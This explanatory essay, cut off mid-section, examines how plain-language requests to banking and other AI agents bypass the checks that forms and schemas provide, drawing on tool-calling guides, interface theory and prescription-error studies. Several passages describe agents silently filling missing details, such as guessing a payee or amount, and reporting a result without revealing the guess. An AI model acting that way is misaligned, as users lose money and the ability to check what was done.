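# What is lost when structured input checks give way to natural language requests

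## From filling in forms to asking in plain words

Most software takes instructions through forms, which are sets of labelled fields that a person fills in to make a request. Flight searches and the payment screens of banking apps are examples. With AI models that can follow ordinary language, a person can instead type or speak a free-form request, meaning one with no fixed fields, and an agent carries it out. An agent is an AI model that can take actions through software as well as answer in text. Free-form requests remove some tedium, but they also remove the check a form provides by rejecting many faulty requests before the software acts on them.

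Some retail banks now offer both forms and plain-language requests in the same app. On 20 March 2026, the British app-based bank Starling began rolling out an assistant that carries out spoken or typed requests, such as organising bill payments, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank rolls out agentic AI financial assistant in the UK* (2026). Customers of Zopa, another British digital bank, can send money to friends and settle invoices by voice, as Tech.eu's *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (2026) reported in September. Both assistants are the banks' own. Outside AI agents can see customers' accounts at big American banks but can't move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

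Suppose a customer tells her own bank's agent, "Pay Sam the usual for the flat on Friday." She has two saved payees called Sam, her landlord Sam Ortiz and her plumber Sam Reid. Her rent was recently £950 and then £980, and the payment history doesn't show whether the higher figure is the new rent or a one-off. Banks encourage requests that are just as vague. Zopa, for example, suggests that customers try "Set up a regular payment to my running club", which gives no amount, interval or starting date.

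### The same payment as a form

On an ordinary payment screen the customer would have to fill in something like this:

| Field | What the form accepts | What the sentence supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from | One of the customer's own accounts | Nothing |
| Payee | One entry from the saved list, where Sam Ortiz and Sam Reid are separate entries | "Sam" |
| Amount | A number of pounds, above zero and within the available balance | "the usual" |
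| Date | One calendar date, today or later | "Friday" |
| Reference | A short text, optional | "for the flat" |

In the software, the middle column corresponds to a schema and a set of validation rules. A schema is a machine-readable description of which fields a request must have and which values each may take. A validation rule is a test that a program applies to an input before acting on it, such as checking that the date is not in the past. Together, the schema and rules are the form's implicit specification. They describe an acceptable payment, even if nobody at the bank ever wrote that description down in a document.

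On the form, the customer has to specify which Sam she means, because the two Sams are on different lines of the list and she can pick only one. She also cannot enter "the usual" as an amount, so she has to choose between £950 and £980 or look up what she owes.

The form cannot check whether she chose the payee she meant. If she taps Sam Reid by mistake and enters £980, the form accepts the request and the plumber receives the rent. Her request is valid because it passes every check, but it is not correct because it does not match what she wants.

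### How the sentence becomes a command

The bank's payment program needs a tool call rather than a request in English. A tool call is a structured command, with named arguments, that an agent sends to a program. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, divides the process into five steps. For the payment to Sam, they would run roughly as follows.

1. The bank's software sends the model the customer's sentence together with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in words and a schema for its arguments. One might be `make_payment`, which needs a payee, an amount and a date.
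2. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps `make_payment(payee: "Sam Ortiz", amount: 980, date: "2026-12-11")`.
3. The bank's software runs the command.
4. The software sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or makes another tool call.

A capable agent would probably go round this loop several times, fetching the list of payees and then the past payments before requesting the new payment. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other code carries out. The bank can therefore keep its existing rules, and its payment program can still reject a date in the past or a sum larger than the balance.

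So the schema survives, but it now checks what the agent sends to the payment program instead of what the customer enters. An empty amount field used to stop the one person who knew the amount or could find it out, but now the error goes to a model that may have to guess.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that enforces this inner check by restricting the model, as it generates each piece of a tool call, to text that fits the schema. If a booking system needs a whole number of passengers, the setting makes the model supply the number 2, where it might otherwise supply the word "two". For the payment to Sam, it would guarantee a numerical amount and, if the schema lists the saved payees, a payee from that list. But £950 and £980 both fit the schema, and so do both Sams. Once the model starts writing the call, it has to fill in every required field. The alternative is to ask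 the customer before making the call.

Whether a model asks for missing information or guesses it depends partly on the model. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location. If someone asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Anthropic's Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask. Its Sonnet models may ask, but they may also infer a value, and the guide's sample call fills in New York and degrees Fahrenheit, neither of which the user requested. This is a developer's illustration, with no figure for how often it happens, but it shows that a tool call can be complete and well formed even when the model has made up part of its content.

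OpenAI recommends that developers apply an "intern test" by checking whether a human intern could use the tool correctly with only the information the model has. If not, the developer should work out what the intern would ask and add the answers to the model's instructions. This is sound advice for questions that come up every time, such as what format a date should take, but it does little for questions no developer can answer in advance, such as which Sam a customer means today.

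### Two gulfs between a person and a system

Interface designers had terms for this problem long before language models. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described two gaps that any interface has to bridge, which writers on design usually credit to Norman. The gulf of execution is the gap between a person's goal and the instructions the system needs. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system has done and the person's understanding of whether the goal has been met.

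Norman's example of the first, retold in York University's *HumanActionCycle Overview* (2010), is an old film projector. To set it up, a person has to thread the reel through a long series of steps that are not at all clear without training. For the second, Hutchins and colleagues describe someone trying to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, with a meter that shows only the current level. The operator can get the rate from the meter, but only by watching it and subtracting. A dial that showed the rate would remove that work.

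A payment form leaves the customer to cross part of the gulf of execution, the distance between her goal and the machine's operations. To pay "the rent", she has to find the right screen and enter a payee, a number and a date. With an agent, she can say roughly what she thinks, but her request still has to be translated. Hutchins and colleagues argue that some structure must always span the gulf, though how much the system provides and how much the user does can vary. The agent now chooses between the two Sams, as well as filling in the form.

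The gulf of evaluation can also get wider. A user who picks Sam Ortiz and types 980 has at least seen those values, but the reply "Done, Sam will get the money on Friday" doesn't show which Sam will be paid or how much. Hutchins and colleagues distinguished interfaces built as a conversation, where the user describes a world that isn't displayed, from interfaces built as a model world, where the user acts directly on displayed objects. They noted that the second kind rules out certain errors, because "you can't point at a nonexistent object". Likewise, a user choosing a Sam from a list that shows Ortiz and Reid has to pick one of them.

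The two designs also seem to invite different attitudes. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early computer with a graphical desktop, Johnson and Roberts observed that pointing-based systems encourage people to think of them as tools, and natural-language systems as assistants or agents. A good human assistant would know who Sam is, so people who think of software as an assistant might leave out the same details they would leave out with a colleague.

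Researchers have since named a further gap, specific to language models. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "gulf of envisioning", coined by Subramonyam and colleagues in 2024, for the distance between what people intend to do with a model and the prompts they end up writing. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that three participants who worked with a spreadsheet agent had trouble turning their goals into instructions. They usually opened with a high-level prompt that left out the assumptions and constraints, which left key decisions to the agent. Three people is a small sample, but they behaved much like the customer paying Sam.

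Frederic Laurent, deputy chief information officer at Starling Bank, said in TechRadar's *'We've removed the biggest barrier to customer AI adoption'* (2026) that some customers get writer's block when the bank's assistant gives them a blank page instead of buttons. To help them, the bank offers a growing set of predefined prompts, much like a menu.

Free-form requests still have advantages over forms. They let people ask for things that no designer foresaw, without learning an interface first. Hutchins and colleagues observed in 1985 that the more closely an interface fits one kind of task, the less people can do with it outside that task. Zopa invites customers to ask for a warning when they have almost spent £50 on coffee in a month, a request unlikely to get its own screen. Laurent told TechRadar that Starling had expected younger or more technically minded customers to use its assistant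 most, but found instead that older customers and newcomers to the bank had taken to it, though he gave no figures.

### The argument in five premises

The case that something valuable goes missing, and that agents should restore it, has five premises.

1. Forms and schemas contain a specification. Whoever designed the payment screen had to decide what a complete payment consists of, and the fields record the decision. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a related case for formal notation in general.
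2. Checking a request against that specification exposes errors early, when they are cheap. Changing a wrong amount on the screen takes seconds, whereas recovering £980 from the plumber takes phone calls and his cooperation.
3. Free-form requests skip the check, and agents fill the gaps silently. A choice that an agent makes to fill a gap without telling the person is a silent assumption. In the example, the agent could make one about the payee and another about the amount.
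4. Agents can recover the function by other means. They can notice that something is missing, infer it from past payments, ask the customer, or show her the finished payment and wait for her approval. Developers can also put a form behind the conversation.
5. Doing so is worth what it costs. Questions and approvals take the customer's time, and she came to the agent to save it.

The first two premises concern forms, and they could be true even if agents never guessed wrong. The third is an old complaint. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over what happens, quotes a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz on "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" in the software agents of that time. The third is also the premise that progress in AI is most likely to undermine. Anthropic already reports that its models differ in how readily they notice a missing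 value. If an agent always noticed, or always inferred the right Sam, there would be little left for the rest of the argument to address.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what is at stake. If a person gets a forecast for the wrong city, they can correct the mistake with one more sentence. A payment to the wrong Sam is much more serious, and a customer might gladly answer one question to prevent it, but she would be less willing to answer five, one for each field of the form she had hoped to avoid.

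## What a form specifies without saying so

The first premise is that a form contains a specification. Most of the payment screen's specification fits into ten lines of JSON Schema, a common notation for describing structured data. The version below leaves out the account and the reference, shortens the list of payees to two, and adds a limit of £5,000 per payment.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
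    "payee":  { "enum": ["Sam Ortiz", "Sam Reid"] },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 5000 },
    "date":   { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
  },
  "required": ["payee", "amount", "date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

JSON Schema has no keyword for today's date, so the bank would also need a line of ordinary code to reject dates in the past.

### What each part rules out

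The `required` line means that every payment must have a payee, an amount and a date. A request in English can leave one of these out, as "Pay Sam on Friday" leaves out the amount. The amount must be a number above zero and no higher than £5,000, and the payee must be one of the saved entries listed after `enum`. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines each of these keywords as a test that a piece of data passes or fails. Data that passes all of them is "valid against the schema".

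Under the rules that Wright and colleagues set out, the schema's `format` is only a label unless the developer turns on a check for it, so by default the word "Friday" would pass as a date. A payment screen can avoid the problem by showing a calendar with past days greyed out. The rule about dates is then spread over the schema, some program code and the design of the screen, and anyone who wanted the whole specification would have to read all three.

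Some rules link two fields. If the bank lets customers repeat a payment, someone who picks "monthly" may also have to give an end date. JSON Schema handles this with `dependentRequired`, which makes one field compulsory when another is present. JSON Schema can't compare the amount with the chosen account's balance, so that check goes into code as well.

A default, such as today's date already filled in, is the designer's guess about what most people want. The customer can see the guess and change it, which she can't do with an agent's silent assumption. *Generic keywords*, a chapter of a guide to JSON Schema, explains that a schema can record a default but that validation doesn't use it to fill in a missing value. So a payment with no date would fail the schema above even if the schema listed a default.

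Customers can also learn from what the form leaves out. It has no field for "only if my salary has arrived", so they can see at a glance that the bank doesn't offer conditional payments. The `additionalProperties` line sets the same kind of limit for software by rejecting any field the schema doesn't list. In an essay on language interfaces, the software company Explosion points out that an application with a chat box still has a set of functions underneath, but users may not see them listed and have to guess. Explosion assumed that the set would be fixed, and advised against turning users' instructions into code and running it. Agents now do this, so their limits are wider than a form's and even harder to see.

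Few developers would set out to write down everything a form specifies. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), which tests how well language models turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications, notes that developers rarely provide such specifications and suggests that companies think they take too much effort. Designing a payment screen produces a partial specification anyway. A schema for the payment data can also serve as documentation. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a recent draft of the standard, defines schemas as documents that "describe and constrain" data, so the rules used to reject an invalid payment also show a new programmer what a payment consists of.

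### Valid payments and correct payments

Four attempts at a payment show how far the specification reaches.

| What the customer enters | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No payee, £950, 11 December | Rejected | The payee is missing |
| Sam Ortiz, −£950, 11 December | Rejected | The amount is not above zero |
| Sam Ortiz, £4,750, 11 December, entered twice because she wants to send £9,500 | Both accepted | Each payment is under £5,000 |
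| Sam Reid, £950, 11 December, meant for Sam Ortiz | Accepted | Sam Reid is on the list |

The payment to Sam Reid is valid but not correct. Stricter rules about payees, amounts or dates would not fix this, because next month the customer may want to pay Sam Reid £950 for a new boiler, and that request would look the same apart from the date.

The two payments of £4,750 are valid, and they are also correct, since together they send the £9,500 she intended. But they defeat the limit, which the bank presumably set to make large transfers harder. The schema checks each payment separately, and the bank needed a rule about the day's total. The schema would have rejected a single payment of £9,500, even though that was exactly what she wanted.

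Researchers who study specifications for software have names for these failures. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and complete if it does reject incorrect behaviour. To measure completeness, a tester takes examples with known right answers, alters the answers, and counts how many of the alterations the specification catches:

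completeness = altered answers rejected ÷ altered answers tried

The same calculation works for the payment form. A tester could start with the correct payment, £950 to Sam Ortiz on 11 December, and alter it in five ways: remove the payee, put a minus sign before the amount, move the date to last month, change Ortiz to Reid, and swap two digits to make £590. The schema and the date rule catch the first three, for a score of 3/5. Testing only the last two would give a score of zero. Lahiri warns that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, and a customer seems much more likely to tap the wrong Sam than to type a minus sign.

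Experts can also miss such holes. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", even though a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. A form whose fields are all optional has the same weakness, because it accepts a blank request.

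More powerful checking doesn't remove the difficulty. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that verification is designed to show that a program meets its specification, and helps little in judging whether the specification captures what anyone intended. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) proposes checking AI-written code against a prose description of what the code should do, but notes that a requirement missing from both will go unnoticed. It also says the description must be written first, since one written afterwards can simply restate what the code does. If an agent picks £950 and then reports "I've paid the usual £950", the report will match the payment whether or not £950 was right.

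According to Lahiri, only the user can say whether a specification is correct. The TiCoder system therefore shows programmers small examples and asks whether each is right. For the prompt "Find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. A programmer who answers no has settled that the result shouldn't contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people can recognise the right specification from an example, even if they left it out of the request.

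### Checking before anything happens

A form also determines when input is checked. Programmers have a maxim for this, "parse, don't validate", from a 2019 essay by Alexis King. A program that validates its input tests it and passes it on unchanged, while one that parses its input converts it into a more structured representation that cannot contain the bad value.

The essay's example is a function that returns the first item of a list, which fails if the list is empty. A program could check for emptiness at the start and pass on an ordinary list, but every later step would have to repeat the check or rely on the earlier one. The essay recommends converting the input into a "non-empty list", which always has a first item. The later steps then need no check, and if a programmer removes the original one, the program won't compile.

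The list of payees on the payment screen works the same way. When the customer taps Sam Ortiz, she supplies a saved entry with an account number attached, so the bank's software doesn't have to work out which Sam she meant. If she types "Sam" to an agent, the payee remains ambiguous, perhaps until several steps into the task.

Late checks can do damage. *Parse, don't validate* borrows the term "shotgun parsing" from security researchers for programs that scatter their checks among their actions. Such a program may act on the good part of an input, discover that another part is bad, and then have to undo what it has done, which isn't always possible. If the customer asks an agent to pay back everyone who came on a weekend trip, and the agent works through the names one at a time, it may send three payments before it reaches the Sam it can't identify. The essay allows a program to read its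 input in several passes as long as it finishes reading before it acts, so an agent could follow the maxim and still hold a long conversation before paying anyone.

The maxim has a new use with AI-written code. *Type Driven Development* (2026), one of a series of posts for programmers, recommends it as one way of "keeping LLM's honest".

### Dijkstra's case for strict notation

Dijkstra made a more general argument in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Since the early days of computing, people had complained that computers executed instructions even when they contained obvious mistakes. Machine code had almost no redundancy, so it was a risky way to give instructions. High-level languages improved matters because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer, though Dijkstra noted that some people found the error messages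 more annoying.

Dijkstra doubted that letting people instruct computers in their native languages would make life easier, though others hoped the machine would then take over more of the work. Communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can give both sides more to do instead of just shifting work from one to the other. A customer who says "Pay Sam the usual" saves herself some typing, but the agent has to search her payment history and she has to check what it chose.

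Dijkstra's essay mainly argues that symbols help people reason because each step has to satisfy a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense. He says Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress came with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Ordinary language feels natural, he wrote, because people can easily use it to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

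Only part of this applies to forms. A payment form is a very narrow interface and turns some mistakes into error messages, though nobody reasons with it as a mathematician reasons with equations. "Pay Sam the usual for the flat on Friday" sounds complete, and its gaps show up only when someone tries to copy it into the form's boxes.

One reply is that a competent listener also filters out nonsense, as a bank clerk would question a payment of minus £950 without needing a validation rule. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, goes further in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, arguing that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. Customers tell a software team roughly what they want, and the team fills some gaps from experience and asks about others, such as whether a daily "average" should be the mean or the median. Brooker thinks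 the specification emerges from these repeated exchanges, and that critics wrongly imagine a single step from a messy request to a perfect program. Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use, and Brooker points out that they now exist.

*Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* accepts the advantages Dijkstra saw in formal notation, but only for the lower layers of computing, such as operating systems and compilers. The essay argues that many modern applications have no settled idea of correctness, and that teams find out what they want by building and releasing something.

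Both replies work best where a draft can be revised before anyone depends on it. A program can go through ten versions first, but a payment to the wrong person has already happened by the time the customer sees the result. Brooker concedes that people may not notice that an answer is wrong and needs another round, and expects programmers to go back to symbolic notation where exact answers matter.

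Every customer who fills in a form sees all the questions its designer thought of. A good listener can also ask about things the designer didn't foresee, such as whether the rent has gone up, but the customer has to rely on the listener to ask.

### What people lose when no fields prompt them

The questions on a form also help the person who answers them. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) start from Norman's model of how people use a system, in which a person sets a goal, forms an intention and then chooses an action. They argue that interface research mostly took the intention for granted, because designers had already matched the actions on the screen to what people were likely to want. Yet even setting an alarm clock involves working out when to leave for work and how long it takes to get ready. With a language model, people have to do this kind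 of planning without on-screen options to guide them, and then put the result into a prompt.

Their running example is a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor" but wants five warm and funny minutes for a friend's retirement party. The gulf of envisioning, as they describe it, consists of three gaps:

- The capability gap is the difficulty of working out how the task should be done, including which details matter. People who make sandwiches every day still leave out steps when they have to describe the process without doing it.
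- The instruction gap is the difficulty of putting an intention into words that the model will take as the person meant them. The authors thought that small changes of wording could alter the output a great deal. This was in 2024, and it is probably the gap that better models have narrowed most.
- The intentionality gap opens when the result comes back. Someone who never planned the toast has no clear idea of what it should contain, and so can't easily tell whether the model could do better.

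The labels are not used consistently. In *Envisioning*, Subramonyam and Seifert (2025) use "intentionality gap" to mean not knowing what the task should be and "capability gap" to mean not knowing what to expect from the output.

In the rent example, a customer who says "the usual" may not notice that there is anything to decide. When the agent reports a payment of £950, the amount looks plausible, and she has no figure of her own to compare it with. A form field can improve a request even if the program behind it never rejects anything, because it makes the person think about the answer.

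Subramonyam and colleagues offer a theory, illustrated with three existing products, but don't measure how much people lose. They focus on open-ended work such as writing, which has no single right answer, whereas the customer can look up her rent. They also accept that planning takes effort and that people may reasonably skip it when any decent toast will do. For harder tasks, they propose tools that detect what a prompt is missing and ask for it, with questions such as "who is your audience?"

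### Whose idea of the task a form records

The bank designed the payment form around its own idea of a payment. In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected on similar grounds to The Coordinator, an office messaging system in which people labelled their messages by intent, for example as a request or a promise. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, she argued that software built on such categories brings with it "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who use it.

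Terry Winograd, who had helped develop the ideas behind the system, compared explicit categories to accounting procedures. Winograd (1994) replied that people who know each other can clear up a vague message in person, but large, scattered organisations can't rely on that and need a shared structure. Suchman (1995) answered in *Speech Acts and Voices* that the critique had started from the premise that people who design such systems are also "designers of organizational life".

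A bank payment is close to the situation Winograd had in mind. The customer doesn't know who runs the payment system, and the receiving bank needs an account number however she refers to her landlord. Suchman's objection is stronger against fields that serve only the designer, such as a phone number that an online shop requires for advertising. The objection is consistent with the premise that forms contain specifications, since categories could hardly control anyone if they specified nothing. But it does imply that an agent that asked the customer about every field would bring back the designer's purposes along with the useful checks.

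Forms can also push people into giving false answers. Suppose the customer wants to pay her rent as soon as her salary arrives, which could be Thursday or the following Monday. The form has no field for that and requires a date, so she enters 11 December. Her payment is valid, but the date is a guess, and the bank's software can't distinguish it from a date she meant. *Tenfold*, a review by the research lab Ink & Switch of ten years of its work, describes the worst case as structure built on wrong assumptions about the world, which forces people to enter "bogus information". Many of the lab's prototypes let people start with loose notes and add structure later, an approach it calls "formality on demand".

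People sometimes leave gaps in a request deliberately. Syme (2025), in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, compares instructions in ordinary language to constraint programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a result must meet and leaves the rest open. Syme considers much of what people call ambiguity to be "useful generality". The customer who says "on Friday" leaves out the hour because she doesn't care about it, and if the time were a required field, she would have to enter a meaningless answer.

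Designers can reduce the problem with optional fields, an "other" option or a box for notes, but each of these weakens the check, since a simple validation rule can't tell whether a note makes sense. The payment form has no way to accept a clear instruction like "as soon as my salary arrives", but an agent with permission to watch the account could wait for the salary and then make an ordinary payment. That payment would still have to pass the bank's existing checks.

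## What early checks catch and what they cost

The second premise is that checking a request exposes errors early, when they are easy to fix. Electronic prescriptions are a good test of this because they combine a form with free text. When an American doctor prescribes through software, the drug and its strength have their own fields, but the directions to the patient, such as "take 1 tablet by mouth once daily", usually go into a text box. These directions show what people write without fields to prompt them, even when they know the subject well and a mistake could hurt someone.

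### Free text inside a form

In *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions*, Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018) analysed the directions in 25,000 prescriptions, drawn at random from the 831,590 new prescriptions that one American pharmacy chain received on 21 July 2014. The sample covered 22,152 prescribers and 501 software products. Two pharmacists sorted the directions by meaning. Two pharmacy technicians then looked for directions so incomplete or ambiguous that staff would probably have to contact the prescriber.

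The most common instruction, "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily", made up about a fifth of the sample, and prescribers had written it in 832 different ways. One wrote "1 (one) Tablet, Oral, QD" and another "take 1 tablet by oral route every day". A pharmacist knows that QD means daily and reads the two alike, so the variety isn't an error in itself. But it makes automatic checking harder, because a program has to find the dose in a sentence before it can compare it with a safe limit.

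The technicians found 3,025 problems in 2,516 of the directions (10.1%), as some directions had more than one. The last column below lists a check that a designer could add for each kind of problem, though Yang and colleagues did not test these checks.

| Problem | Example | Share of problems | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dose | Atenolol 50 mg tablet, "BID" (twice daily) | 53.6% | Required field |
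| No place on the body | Skin gel, "TOP QAM" (on the skin, every morning) | 17.0% | Required field for creams and gels |
| Information that belongs elsewhere | A request to dispense the generic version | 15.8% | None that is simple |
| Conflict with the drug ordered | Metronidazole 250 mg tablet, "5 mL, oral, three times daily" | 5.6% | Rule linking two fields |
| Contradiction or nonsense | "daily, M W Friday (not daily)" | 3.1% | One choice from a list of frequencies |
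| Needless repetition | The same dose given twice in different words | 2.2% | Separate fields |
| No frequency | "Take 1 tab 1 orally" | 2.0% | Required field |
| Not in English, unreadable or cut off | "Take 2 tablets in the am and take 2 tablets in" | 0.7% | Separate fields |

In nearly three-quarters of the problems, the dose, place or frequency was missing. A form catches blanks more easily than any other mistake. Conflicts with the drug were rarer, but a reader can miss them because each half of the conflict looks fine alone. For example, a rule that compares the unit of the dose with the form of the drug would reject an order for 5 millilitres of a tablet.

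These shares indicate what a form might have prevented, but the study had no comparison group of prescribers who used fully structured directions, and nobody checked whether patients were harmed. Some missing details also matter less than others. The technicians found a problem in 235 of the 253 directions to apply something to the affected area twice a day, usually a missing amount. Yang and colleagues recommend that software make prescribers choose an amount, such as "thin layer" or "pea-size". A hurried prescriber might choose the first option for every cream, which would complete the direction without making it more useful.

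Yang and colleagues, however, think 10.1% is an underestimate, since a pharmacist would have noticed subtler problems than the technicians did. Several of the researchers worked for Surescripts, whose network carries many American prescriptions and which now offers a tool for structuring directions, so they had some interest in the result. But other research also found frequent problems with directions. BMJ's *Electronic transmission of outpatient prescriptions still requires significant pharmacist oversight* (2020) describes a study by Zheng and colleagues of nearly 530,000 prescriptions at a mail-order pharmacy, in which almost half the directions had quality problems such as missing information. That is far more than 10.1%, probably because Yang's team counted only problems likely to delay the pharmacy. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* also reports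 that the most common errors needing a pharmacist's help came from the instructions field.

### Directions that no list would have held

The same 25,000 prescriptions also provide a strong argument against replacing the text box with a menu. Once the pharmacists had grouped the directions by meaning, 25 instructions accounted for 51.2% of the sample. A menu of those 25 would have made the 832 versions of "once daily" unnecessary, but it would have covered only about half of the prescriptions.

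But the sample contained 3,797 different instructions, and 3,223 of them appeared three times or fewer. These rare instructions accounted for about 16% of prescriptions. One, which appeared only once, was to put a drop in the right eye every 15 minutes for the first hour, then every hour for the rest of the day, then four times daily. No closed list would have included all of these, and a list based on that day's prescriptions would have missed the new ones the next day. Yang and colleagues conclude that prescribers will still need free text for complicated directions.

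A form can express more requests if it offers parts to combine instead of finished sentences. Many prescribing systems have a tool that lets the doctor choose an action, a dose, a route and a frequency, and then joins the choices into one direction. A few choices in each field can produce thousands of combinations. Some of these tools also let the doctor add a sentence at the end, and that sentence may contradict the choices above it.

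Prescribers also put information in the wrong field. U.S. Pharmacist (2016) describes a study of 26,341 free-text notes from prescribers to pharmacists, 66.1% of which contained information that had its own field elsewhere on the prescription. The researchers suspected that some of the software was too restrictive or hard to use, and that the 140-character limit on directions had pushed text into the less restricted notes field.

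ScriptSure, which makes prescribing software, has responded by restricting free-form notes. Its help page, *Notes to Pharmacist Field*, last modified in July 2025, says that these notes are off by default and that users mostly pick from a list of coded notes. ScriptSure justifies this by citing the view of pharmacies and the prescribing network that more than 95% of notes are redundant, confusing or contradictory. The researchers behind the 2016 figures were less critical, judging 28.6% of notes appropriate. With free-form notes off, a doctor with good reason to send such a note would have to find a code for it or telephone.

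### Structure added after the doctor has finished

The American standard for electronic prescriptions already had an optional structured format for directions when Yang and colleagues did their study, but hardly anyone used it. Twelve years later, regulators have made some parts of a prescription stricter and left the directions mostly alone. To be certified, prescribing software must pass the test in *§ 170.315(b)(3) Electronic prescribing* (2025), published by the US health department's technology office (ASTP/ONC). The software must measure oral liquid medicines only in millilitres. It must also put a zero before the decimal point in amounts below one and leave out zeros at the end of a decimal, since a reader who misses the point could take ".5" for 5 or "5.0" for 50. During the test, the developer tries to prescribe a liquid in teaspoons or a similar unit, and the software passes only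 if it prevents this. The criterion doesn't mention structured directions.

Certified products have until 31 December 2027 to adopt a newer version of the prescribing standard, according to ASTP/ONC's *New and Updated Electronic Prescription Functionality* (2025). That version revises the optional format for structured directions, as PRWeb's *CMS Names NCPDP ePrescribing Standards in Final Rule* notes, but doesn't require doctors to use it.

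Software now adds much of the structure after a doctor has written the directions. Surescripts (2024) has a tool that translates free-text directions into the structured format. The tool already covered medication histories, and in November 2024 Surescripts extended it to new prescriptions. It handled 12.7% of the network's electronic prescribing transactions in 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Surescripts Report Highlights Data Quality, Automation Improvements in E-Prescribing* (2026). Doctors can still type complicated directions themselves, and Surescripts advises software makers to consider clearing any pre-filled direction first, so that the two don't conflict.

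Translation handles the 832 ways of writing "once daily" well, but it can't do much for the atenolol prescription that said only "BID", because the doctor never gave a dose. The tool can leave the dose blank, somebody can assume one tablet, or the pharmacy can call the doctor. An agent is in much the same position when it has to complete a payment command and the customer's sentence doesn't include an amount.

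### A children's hospital before and after

A stronger test compares the same kind of work with and without structured input. A change at the University Children's Hospital Zurich allowed such a comparison in March 2019, when its general wards began prescribing through a computerised order system. Until then, doctors had written prescriptions on paper charts or entered them in partly structured electronic charts.

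*Prescribing errors in children* (Satir, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2023) compared 500 children admitted between October and December 2018 with 500 admitted in the same months of 2019. A pharmacist reviewed all 5,022 prescriptions from each child's first 24 hours on the ward, or first 24 hours back there after planned surgery. The share with at least one error fell from 69.2% to 22.8%. Most errors in both years were minor, such as giving a product name without naming the active ingredient, so the researchers separately counted those that might have harmed the child.

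| Potentially harmful errors per 100 prescriptions | Before | After | What the new system did about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong information | 8.7 | 1.9 | Standard entries, with only suitable routes on offer |
| Duplicated drug | 1.5 | 0.4 | Automatic check |
| Clashing drugs | 0.3 | 0.3 | Automatic check |
| Wrong dose or timing | 5.6 | 5.2 | No automatic dose check |
| Clashing orders on paper and screen | 0.2 | 0.6 | Nothing |
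| All types | 18.4 | 10.5 | |

For the most part, only the kinds of errors that the system checked for became less common. There were 203 dosing errors of any severity in each period. A dose field that accepts any number ensures that a prescription includes a dose, but in a children's ward the right dose depends on the child's weight. Satir and colleagues suggest adding an automatic dose check.

Clashing drugs are an exception, since the system did check for them. Satir and colleagues suggest that doctors had grown tired of alerts or found the tool awkward. There were only about seven such errors before and nine after, so the study could hardly have shown an effect either way.

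The new system also created some errors. After the change, the most common problem with information was an unnecessary selection from a list, such as marking a drug for use inside the cheek when that made no sense. Doctors still had to prescribe a few treatments on paper, and some children ended up with two valid orders for the same drug, sometimes at slightly different doses.

The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes during the year may have contributed to the improvement. The two pharmacists who reviewed a shared sample agreed only moderately on whether a prescription contained an error, and barely at all on how serious it was. The size of the drop also depends on whether errors are counted per prescription or per admission. In the new system, changing a dose often created a second prescription, which raised the number of prescriptions and so lowered the error rate per 100.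 Potentially harmful errors fell by 43% per prescription but by only about a third per admission, from 84 to 57 for every 100 children. The fall in missing information is too large for the extra prescriptions to explain.

### Wrong numbers that look right

Wrong numbers are harder to catch than blanks because a field that rejects a blank will still accept £590 from someone who meant £950. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, cite their own laboratory work, which suggests that people using ordinary numeric keyboards enter about 3.5% of numbers wrongly without noticing. At that rate, a customer who typed one payment amount a week would make nearly two unnoticed mistakes a year, though people may well take more care with their own money than with numbers in an experiment.

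Thimbleby and colleagues argue that designers share the blame, because some devices turn a corrected slip into a new error. Suppose a customer wants to enter £9.50 and presses the decimal point twice. She notices, presses delete once and types 50. Several common designs ignore the second point, so delete removes the only one and the amount becomes £950.

To compare designs, the researchers wrote a program that simulates typing. It picks a target number, converts it into keystrokes and adds random slips, such as a repeated, missing or swapped key. With a set probability, the simulated user then notices a slip and corrects it. The researchers ran 100 million entries on each of eight designs and used two measures:

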